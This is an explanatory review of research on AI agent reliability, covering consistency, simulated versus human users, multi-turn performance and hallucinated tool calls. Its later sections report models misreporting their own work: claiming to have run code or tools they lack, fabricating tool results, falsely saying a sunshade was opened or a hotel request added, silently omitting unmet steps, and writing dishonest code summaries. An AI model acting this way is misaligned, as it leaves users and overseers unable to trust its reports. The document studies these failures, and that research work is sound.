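Testing agents on only five runs per task makes them look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0 for consistency, but its average score over five runs is 0.2, because on some tasks it gets the same result in four or all five runs by chance.

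Four readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint by Rabanser and colleagues calculated outcome consistency. The researchers acknowledge the mistake in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Consistency figures copied from the preprint may therefore be wrong.

### What the Princeton study found

The consistency results suggest one reason why reliability rose less than accuracy. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues see as a weakness in planning. The order doesn't matter if the steps are independent, but an agent that cancels a traveller's old flight before finding a new one risks leaving the traveller with no flight.

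The researchers suggest that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones because they can solve a task in more ways. The metric may also contribute to the difference, because an agent that fails a task every time gets the highest consistency score for it, so a weak model can score well on tasks it cannot do.

*τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from the Princeton team, covers 13 agents. On average, they kept 97% of their normal accuracy when tools failed and 91% when requests were reworded, though the worst agent kept only 74% on the reworded requests. The team had GPT-4o reword the requests to imitate the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One GAIA question became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls".

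When tasks were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA's research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request allows only a few sensible tool calls, however the customer phrases it, while a slight misreading of an open-ended research question can lead to a completely different search. Some of the loss may also come from GPT-4o leaving out details the agent needed when it reworded the tasks. The automatic filter removed only formatting debris and very short versions, so it could have missed such omissions.

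The comparison with tool faults is uncertain because the fault test may have been mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries each faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. About a tenth of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would remain after all three retries, so with 20% of calls faulty, only about 2% of all calls would reach the agent as failures. In the paper's description, however, the agent itself retries the calls. If the test ran that way, agents faced more failures.

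On the airline tasks, the agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, ranged from 0.42 to 0.75 for the 13 agents on the results page. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and five agents scored below it. In the published study, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could tell even modestly well which of their runs had succeeded. An airline that checked only the low-confidence cases would therefore miss many of the failures.

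The researchers set the randomness of the models' word choice to zero where they could. They note that this may overestimate reliability, since an agent sometimes needs randomness to reach its best accuracy. Reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran on their defaults, so their results are not quite comparable with those of other models.

### Would better models be reliable anyway?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time. An agent can also be accurate on a benchmark's own wording and much less accurate when the tasks are worded differently. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable too. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, since it would be perfectly consistent and right to be fully confident every time. They reply that current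 models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

How far the objection holds for consistency depends on the success rate. If an agent's average success rate is a, its average outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 99.1%, the top score on the telecom tasks, that minimum is 0.96, so a model this accurate has to be consistent. At 51.3%, the top score on the bank tasks, the minimum is almost zero, so the average success rate gives almost no indication of whether the same tasks fail each time. The objection therefore holds for the telecom tasks but not, for now, for the bank tasks. Even on the telecom tasks, a high score does not show that the agent would cope with different wording.

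### Errors in the answer key

The Princeton study left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because they contained errors, and its results page lists several kinds. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Other tasks required the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight it was not allowed to cancel. Some requests were ambiguous, and some were impossible because they referred to dates in the past.

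If a task's answer key violates the policy, an agent that follows the policy fails the task. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 tasks with faulty answer keys, accuracy rose for every model. Predictability and safety improved for almost all of them, partly because agents were no longer penalized for being confident about correct answers. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so low consistency is probably a weakness of the agents rather than a result of faulty answer keys.

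With only 26 tasks left in the smaller set, each is worth almost four percentage points. Even with all 50 tasks, Inspect Evals reports a standard error of 7.1 points for GPT-5's airline score when each task is run once. A gap of a few points between two models on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Sierra included corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in τ³-bench, so scores from before and after March 2026 may not be comparable. Leaked test tasks can also distort scores. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

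### Simulated users and real people

A simulated user may also make the tasks easier or harder than a real customer would. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user with people and kept the agent and the grading the same.

In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 original tasks. Three separate groups covered every task, which showed how much people differ from one another. The researchers then compared 31 simulated users with the people. The simulated users were more polite and more uniform, gave all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people were more likely to object. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people.

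The researchers combined the differences into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap in the agent's success rates was smaller. At a given level of difficulty, success rates differed by an average of 8.1 percentage points between groups of people, and by 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o as the simulated user. A model can apparently imitate customers poorly and still give roughly the right success rate. The difference was larger for other models, at up to 22 points.

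The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found larger errors on particular tasks. It first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate on the 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a wider gap than that between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

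They then chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. A task's level was the number of times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, so the average success rate with that user was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. The difference is small because larger differences at individual levels partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but with only 39.0% on those it had completed in three of the five.

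Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that fails a task five times in a row has often had some bad luck, and would do better on that task in any new set of runs. With three tasks at each level, one unusual task can also shift the result considerably.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A test with a single simulated user would miss the dialect gap. The study used only GPT-4o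 as the agent, so the gap may be different for current models.

Researchers have tried to make simulated customers more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user simulators trained on real conversations between people and assistants. Assistants performed noticeably worse with these simulated users than with the usual cooperative ones. But realism in chat may not carry over to customer service. UserLM-8B, a small model of this type, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most general-purpose models.

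The participants also rated each conversation, and their ratings had little to do with whether the database check passed. The check scores making a booking the same as correctly refusing to make one, and it doesn't count how many questions the customer had to answer. Simulated users could not replace these ratings because they judged the agent more favourably than people did. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall rating by 18% of the scale.

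The people in both studies worked from a written instruction, as the simulated users did. They knew what they wanted before the conversation began, unlike some real customers.

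## Experiments that reveal the user's request piece by piece

Customers often leave details out of their first message, such as a traveller's preference for a window seat, and supply them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models could usually do from one complete instruction and found that the models did much worse when the same instruction was revealed over several turns.

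### One instruction in five pieces

One of the tasks is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The researchers split the problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first gives only the goal: "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The others add that the opponent is Jay's sister, that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that the target is 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will calculate three hours, and must then correct that answer when the user mentions the melting.

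GPT-4o-mini plays the user. At each turn it reveals at most one piece of the request, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it to match. Nobody tells the model under test that more details will follow. A program grades each answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The model therefore gets several tries when the request comes in pieces, but only one when it gets the full instruction at once.

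Splitting an instruction could lose some of its information, which would make the comparison unfair. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance on these joined messages, so lost information and new wording can explain only a small part of any larger drop. The rest must come from spreading the pieces over several turns. The control was likely to come out well, because the researchers had already discarded instructions on which the joined version scored less than 80% of the original, but it still shows that the instructions they kept were intact.

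### A lower average and a wider spread

The full experiment used 600 instructions for six kinds of task: writing Python functions, database queries and tool calls; solving maths problems; describing tables; and summarizing documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms (full, joined and in pieces), which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Each conversation received a score from 0 to 100.

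Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, with an average relative drop of 39%. Some of the largest drops were in tool calls, the task closest to an agent's work, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 and GPT-4.1 from 94.7 to 62.9. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

Two measures describe the drop. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, which represents its best runs. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good and bad runs. When the instruction was given in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, averaged over instructions and models. Good and bad runs of the same task then differed by about 50 points.

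Laban and colleagues conclude that models lose much more reliability than ability. On pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six kinds, the measures exaggerate this contrast. In the paper's example, a task that succeeds in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A fall in the success rate from 100% to 60% therefore leaves aptitude unchanged and counts entirely as unreliability. The result means that models can still do most of the tasks when the request arrives in pieces, but not reliably.

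When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable at every number, even two. But the same models did no worse on a translation task in which each turn added two more sentences to translate. New sentences leave the earlier translations correct, but a detail like the melting snowballs changes the whole answer. An airline's agent would therefore probably have more trouble with a late request for a window seat, which may rule out the flight it has chosen, than with a late question about baggage.

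### Four proposed causes

The researchers searched the recorded conversations for patterns that accompanied failure, and proposed four causes.

Models often answer too early. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses may conflict with what the user says later.

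Models also rely too much on their earlier wrong answers, adding to them instead of starting again. By the end of a conversation, answers were typically 20 to 300% longer than when models received the full instruction at once. Even the programs that worked were 27% longer.

The summarizing task suggests that models neglect the middle of a conversation. The user supplied new documents at each turn, and the model cited them in its summary. At the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second and third turns.

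Long replies are a fourth possible cause. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50% higher than those with the longest. The researchers think long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as the user's requirements. The exception was tool calls, where conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest.

These are correlations, so causation could run the other way. A model may write more when it is already struggling, or answer later on problems it understands better. The evidence against answering early is stronger, because an experiment with reminders also supports it.

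### Lower temperature and reminders

Since the problem looked like unreliability, the researchers tried making the model's word choice less random. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received full instructions. When the instructions came in pieces, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and to 29.7 when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Even at zero temperature, one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

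The researchers also tried repeating what the user had said. In one version, the user restated all the earlier pieces in every message. In another, the user recapped everything in one extra message at the end. The table gives average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with a running restatement | 61.8 | 65.3 |
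| In pieces, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |

The running restatement recovered about a fifth of GPT-4o's loss, and the final recap about half. A harness could add the restatement automatically, but it could not time the recap, because it cannot identify the user's last message in advance.

The recap contains the same information as the joined message, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The difference is that the recap follows a conversation that includes the model's own wrong answers. This is the study's best evidence that old answers mislead the model, which would be a case of self-conditioning. It also supports the researchers' advice to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong, and to put all the requirements in the first message.

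### Rewriting the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead think the models are as able as before but misread what the user wants. Developers train models to be helpful, so it is reasonable for a model to guess what a typical user would mean and give a provisional answer. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may take this as agreement. The researchers also argue that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information to tell what a particular user means.

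The argument about missing information applies to the early turns, but it does not explain failures at the end of these conversations. By then the user has supplied every detail, and the joined messages show that those details are enough.

As a remedy, the researchers separated understanding the request from carrying it out. One model call reads the conversation and rewrites it as a single complete request in the user's voice. Another call answers that request without seeing the original conversation. A model wrote the short list of rules for the rewriting by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions that had worked. One rule is to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

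On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 48.5 when it received the instruction in pieces and 72.6 when the rewriting step was added. Its scores on full instructions average 91 (the paper prints 92.7, which does not match the four task scores), so rewriting recovered a little over half of the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, rewriting added 20 points, while a plain summary of the conversation added 1 and a memory tool added 3. Forgetting the facts was therefore probably not the model's main difficulty.

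Both diagnoses could explain why rewriting works. Rewriting clarifies what the user wants, as Liu and colleagues intended, but it also removes the model's old answers from its input.

### Users who change their minds

Real users also correct themselves and move on to other tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested nine newer models in conversations where the user adds a detail, corrects one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switches to a related task (booking a restaurant after finding it). The researchers built each conversation backwards from an existing test question, so the user's final request was that question and its original checker could grade the answer. In the main test, each kind of change happened twice over seven turns. The table gives GPT-5.5's success rates.

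| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details added | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details corrected | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three changes | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Switching tasks did the most harm in maths and database queries, while adding details gradually did the most harm in search. Each column has only 50 to 200 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. In search, for example, GPT-5.5 did better with all three changes than with added details alone, probably by chance.

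Other models varied more. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on software repair, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but largely because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on reading files. Its score might have been very different with a higher limit.

To find out why task switches are hard, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations what the user currently wanted. Its answer was correct 98% of the time after two additions and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two switches. Misunderstanding what the user wants therefore seems to explain much of the loss when users switch tasks, but little of it when they only add details.

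Restating the exact current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved with a single complete request. As with the recap, the earlier conversation apparently still hurt performance.

### Training a model on its own best behaviour

A model that can solve a task when the pieces of the request are joined already has the ability it needs. Chen, Wu and Leskovec's *Found in Conversation* (2026) used this ability to make each model its own teacher. Each model was first trained on example conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a specific missing detail, until it has everything it needs.

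In the next stage, the model being trained (the student) goes through a conversation in pieces and writes its own replies along the way. A copy of the original model (the teacher) receives the joined message. Training then adjusts the student so that its probabilities for each token of the final answer match the teacher's, by minimizing

loss = average over answer tokens of JS(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

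JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.

The researchers tried this on five small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On maths problems given in pieces, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its original score of 71.5% on joined messages. All five models reached 92 to 100% of their original joined scores on these problems. The first stage alone raised Llama-3.1-8B to 55.6%, so learning to wait and ask accounted for less than half of its gain. After a little extra training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls. The smallest model improved on problems given in pieces, but its score on joined messages fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

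Training can remove most of the loss, so it is not built into language models. It is still unclear whether this holds for large models or real users, because the training and the tests used the same kind of cooperative simulated user. In a small check on 20 problems, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5% when the user gave false numbers and later corrected them, compared with 71.0% when the user did not. The tests did not include users who switch tasks.

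### How far the 2025 result still holds

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (September 2026) found smaller losses on a different task. They gave ten models 750 questions that require combining facts from several documents. At each turn, the software searched a document collection and added what it found to the model's input. When the questions came in pieces, answer scores fell by an average of 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, although its unreliability nearly doubled. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the strongest model in the study, lost 5.4 points.

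Averaged over the seven search methods, scores were 5.8 points lower in the joined-message control than with the original question, and spreading the pieces over several turns raised them by 0.6 points. The average loss therefore came from the new wording, which made the searches less accurate, and repeated searches later made up for some of it. Without any search, rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points and spreading the pieces over turns lowered them by another 1.5.

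Evidence from real questions points in the same direction, though less clearly. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses conversations between patients and verified physicians on Reddit. Five models, including GPT-5, answered the patients' questions from 238 of these conversations, and GPT-4o graded the answers against the physicians' replies. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first question and the third. After a wrong answer, the next answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to be wrong, depending on the model. That ratio alone does not show that one error caused the next, since some patients' cases may be harder. The patients also wrote their follow-up questions in response to the physician, so the questions may not fit what the model had said.

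The 2025 finding still held for GPT-5.2, which lost nearly half its score on four of the original tasks. GPT-5.5 did better when users only added details, losing 3 to 7% of its score on maths, database queries and software repair, but 29% on search. The two tests are not directly comparable because Tack and colleagues spread the details over three turns, while conversations on the original maths task averaged more than five turns in the runs by Chen and colleagues.

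Newer models can still do worse when a request arrives in pieces, but how much worse depends heavily on the model and the task. The 39% average describes models from 2025 and earlier and is not a good estimate for today's models. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### Asking for missing details

An agent could avoid many wrong guesses by asking the user for missing information. Laban and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of this. Shaikh and colleagues found that people were 15 times as likely as models to ask a follow-up question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave software agents incomplete descriptions of faults. The agents fixed more faults when they could get the missing information from the user, but they had trouble recognizing that anything was missing. Models in the sharding experiment also usually attempted an answer at the first turn on four of the six tasks.

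Telling a model to wait is not a dependable solution. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of making models wait without training them. They instructed the model to hold back until the user had given every necessary fact, or had it mark each reply as ready or not ready. In the other two methods, either GPT-4o-mini or the model itself judged at each turn whether the model had enough information. Across five models, accuracy fell in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and method. Only the two largest models improved, by at most 7 points. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own readiness, its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 4.4%, presumably because it almost never decided that it had enough information.

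This also casts doubt on the idea that early answers alone cause the failures, since forcing models to wait should then have helped more. Models have to recognize whether they have enough information to answer, and the full training method taught them to do so. The share of conversations that ended without an attempted answer, even though the user had given every detail, fell from 5 to 22% before training to 1 to 3% afterwards. Larger and newer models may judge this better without special training, but the experiment included none.

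These tests probably underestimate the benefit of asking clarifying questions, because the simulated user eventually supplies every detail even if the model doesn't ask. A real traveller might never say which fee to refund unless the agent asks.

Liu and colleagues argue that users expect a provisional answer straight away and do not want repeated requests for clarification. An agent therefore has good reason to suggest flights before it knows every preference, because the traveller can easily reject a suggestion. But it should still find out which of two Thursday bookings the traveller meant before cancelling a ticket.

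## Tests of invented and wrong tool calls

An agent that understands a request can still get the tool call wrong. Researchers often call all such errors hallucinated tool use, but some are easier to catch than others. The table gives a hypothetical airline example of each kind. A format check is a program that compares a call with the tool's definition before the harness runs it.

| Error | Example | Would a format check catch it? |
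|---|---|---|
| Non-existent tool | The agent calls a seat-upgrade tool that the airline never built | Yes |
| Unsuitable tool | The traveller asks about a refund and the agent searches for flights | No |
| Invented argument | The agent adds one checked bag without asking how many the traveller has | Only if the value breaks the tool's rules |
| False report | The agent writes "I've requested your refund" but never called the refund tool | No |
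| Fabricated result | The agent lists Friday flights that no search returned | No |
| Valid call, wrong outcome | The agent cancels the wrong one of two Thursday bookings | No |

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a test of in-car assistants from BMW, defines a tool that sets the temperature. The tool accepts a number from 16 to 28 in steps of 0.5, and one of three seat zones. A format check would reject 35 degrees, a zone called "rear" or any extra argument. The definition also requires the driver to state the temperature explicitly, but a format check has no access to what the driver said. If the driver only complains of the cold and the model sets 22 degrees, the call passes the check even though the model invented the temperature.

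Each kind of error needs its own test. Researchers can compare a call with a list of accepted answers, remove the tool a request needs, compare the agent's reply with the log of its calls, or inspect the records after the run ends.

### Matching calls and declining to call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a standard test of whether models write correct function calls. In its simplest tasks, the model gets a question and descriptions of one or more functions. A program breaks the model's call into its parts and compares the function name and arguments with the accepted answers. The program does not have to run the functions, so the test can cover thousands of them.

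The leaderboard is now in its fourth version, which has 5,106 tasks according to EvalScope, a software package for testing models. In 1,124 of them, none of the available functions fits the request, and the correct response is to call none. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the other categories, which include requests that need several calls at once and conversations in which a function or a necessary detail is missing. Other tasks test web search and memory.

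Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, report these scores for version 4, in percent:

| Model | One-turn calls, expert-written | One-turn calls, user-written | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | Declining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 61.4 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 83.1 | 60.8 | 80.0 | 61.7 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
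| GPT-5.2 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 48.5 | 75.5 | 45.8 | 88.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 80.9 | 35.4 | 7.0 | 17.6 | 77.2 | 40.4 |

Web search and memory together make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn conversations 30%, and the other three columns 10% each. None of these models is among today's strongest, but the table still shows that one-turn scores are a poor guide to performance in multi-turn conversations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, nearly matches Gemini 3 Pro on one-turn calls but scores 25 points lower in multi-turn conversations.

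The score for declining to call a tool is easy to misread, because a model that never calls one gets full marks. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) tested Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialized in mathematical proofs that had almost stopped calling tools. It got 11% of simple Python calls right and declined correctly 96% of the time. After a little training as an agent restored its habit of calling tools, it got 94% of the calls right but declined correctly only 22% of the time.

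### An in-car assistant with missing tools

CAR-bench tests, in conversation, when an in-car assistant calls tools and when it declines. The assistant has 58 tools, such as those for climate, navigation and email, and must follow 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. A language model plays the driver. In 100 ordinary tasks, the assistant has everything it needs. In another 90, Kirmayr and colleagues removed a tool, one of its arguments or part of a result, so the assistant has to admit that it cannot do what the driver wants. In the last 50, which are ambiguous, the assistant should first look for the answer itself, for instance in the driver's saved preferences, and ask only if several options remain.

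On the ordinary and ambiguous tasks, a wrong action fails the run even if the assistant later reverses it, because an unexpected action, such as opening a window, could distract the driver. The researchers ran every task three times. The table gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs (pass^3).

| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
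| GPT-5 | 76%, 66% | 74%, 60% | 46%, 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74%, 61% | 74%, 57% | 56%, 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77%, 67% | 63%, 52% | 56%, 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 67%, 59% | 56%, 41% | 38%, 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 53%, 48% | 37%, 32% | 28%, 22% |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 64%, 57% | 39%, 31% | 34%, 22% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on ordinary tasks but 11 points lower on impossible ones, so a model that uses tools well does not necessarily admit when one is missing. xLAM-2-32B, a model trained specifically to call tools, scored 38% on the ordinary tasks and 24% on the impossible ones.

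In one impossible task, the researchers removed the tool that opens the sunshade, which must be open before the sunroof can open. GPT-4.1 opened the sunroof and told the driver that the sunshade was open too. False claims like this made up about 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures the researchers analysed on these tasks. GPT-5 more often left something out. One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open before it turns on the air conditioning. When the position of one rear window was missing, GPT-5 closed the driver's window and turned on the air conditioning without mentioning the rear window. About 70% of its failures were omissions like this, which would be harder for a driver to notice than a false claim.

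About 90% of GPT-5's failures on the ambiguous tasks came from acting too early. In one run, the driver said "Turn on the fan." GPT-5 looked for a saved preference, found none, and chose level 1 without asking the driver.

On impossible tasks, the simulated driver is told what is missing and judges whether the assistant has admitted it, so the driver's mistakes become grading mistakes. The researchers reviewed GPT-5's failures over five runs and found that, on 8 of the 90 impossible tasks, the simulated driver alone had caused at least one run to fail. The consistency scores are therefore probably somewhat too low.

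### Does learning to reason make models invent tools?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason before it answers makes it invent more tools. They chose 296 tools, such as one that finds a restaurant's address, and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each that only that tool could answer. The model had no tools for one request and a single irrelevant tool for the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each reply stated that the needed tool was missing. Using the irrelevant tool or making up an answer counted as a hallucination.

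The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on artificial tool tasks, once with written reasoning and once without. The data and rewards were the same both times. They also tried two remedies on the version with reasoning.

| Version of the model | Hallucinates with no tools | Hallucinates with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
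| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning and a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, then trained to be honest | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the main factor. But the version with reasoning also learned much more from its training. Its score on tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the version without reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more.

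Training on school maths problems, with no tools involved, also raised both hallucination rates, so the model had not simply picked up a habit of calling tools. It also still followed instructions in general, since the version trained on tool tasks lost less than three points on two tests of instruction following.

Comparisons of existing models showed the same pattern. In all eight pairs, the version with more reasoning hallucinated more in both tests, though often only slightly. In the test with no tools, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its rate from 5.1% to 8.8%, or from 15 to 26 of the 296 replies. For the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, the rate was 1.0% for the ordinary version and 4.4% for the reasoning version.

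The proposed explanation is that maths training has unintended side effects inside the network. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the maths training, using a similarity score that is 1 when nothing has changed. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer on maths problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. Perhaps maths training disturbs the parts of the model that recognize when a tool is missing. An analysis in the paper's appendix weakens this explanation. After the training on tool tasks, which produced the 90% and 100% rates in the table, the model's activity had changed about as much on maths problems as on tool requests. The researchers say they do not have a full causal account.

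In CAR-bench, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 56% of the impossible tasks with reasoning turned on and 37% without it. Some of that gain may come from following the car's rules better, which the score also requires, but Kirmayr and colleagues also found that outright false claims were rarer with reasoning.

The disagreement may come from differences in what the training rewards. Every problem in the maths set has an answer, and the artificial tool tasks come with the tools they need, so training on them never rewards a model for saying that it cannot help. Commercial developers can also reward that response. If this is right, reasoning training makes models invent tools when it includes no impossible tasks, and the problem is not inherent to reasoning.

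### Actions that never happened

Some models also claim to have used tools they do not have. In April 2025, the non-profit lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of o3 that Transluce tested could not run code but often claimed to have done so. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". In another, it gave a user a supposed prime number and described the test it claimed to have run. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a copying mistake. Transluce found this behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

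Transluce suggested lost memory as one possible cause of o3's made-up accounts. OpenAI's software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input at each new turn, so when a user asked o3 how it had found an answer, it no longer had any record of that work, and the easiest way to reply was to make up an account.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show large improvements in 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test whose prompts assume an ability the model lacks. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote out a tool call and its result, as if a real database had returned it. Mythos Preview instead responded that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

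Agents can also misdescribe their own work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June card puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for the new generation and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The improvement has not been steady, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This differs from inventing a tool result, but it also leaves the user with a false account. OpenAI still tests for deceptive behaviour, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking it added a check for a fault it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Each company designs its own tests and runs them on its own models, so their rates are not comparable with each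 other or with those in *The Reasoning Trap*.

### Calls that leave the wrong records

An agent's false report matters most when the user relies on it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a guest who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

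ThinkingBox therefore grades the final records, as τ-bench does. A model judges only what a database cannot show, such as whether the agent warned the guest that the hotel could not guarantee a quiet room. The test has 507 tasks in retail, car insurance, travel, banking and consulting. Microsoft ran 12 models on every task 20 times, each time from a fresh copy of the records.

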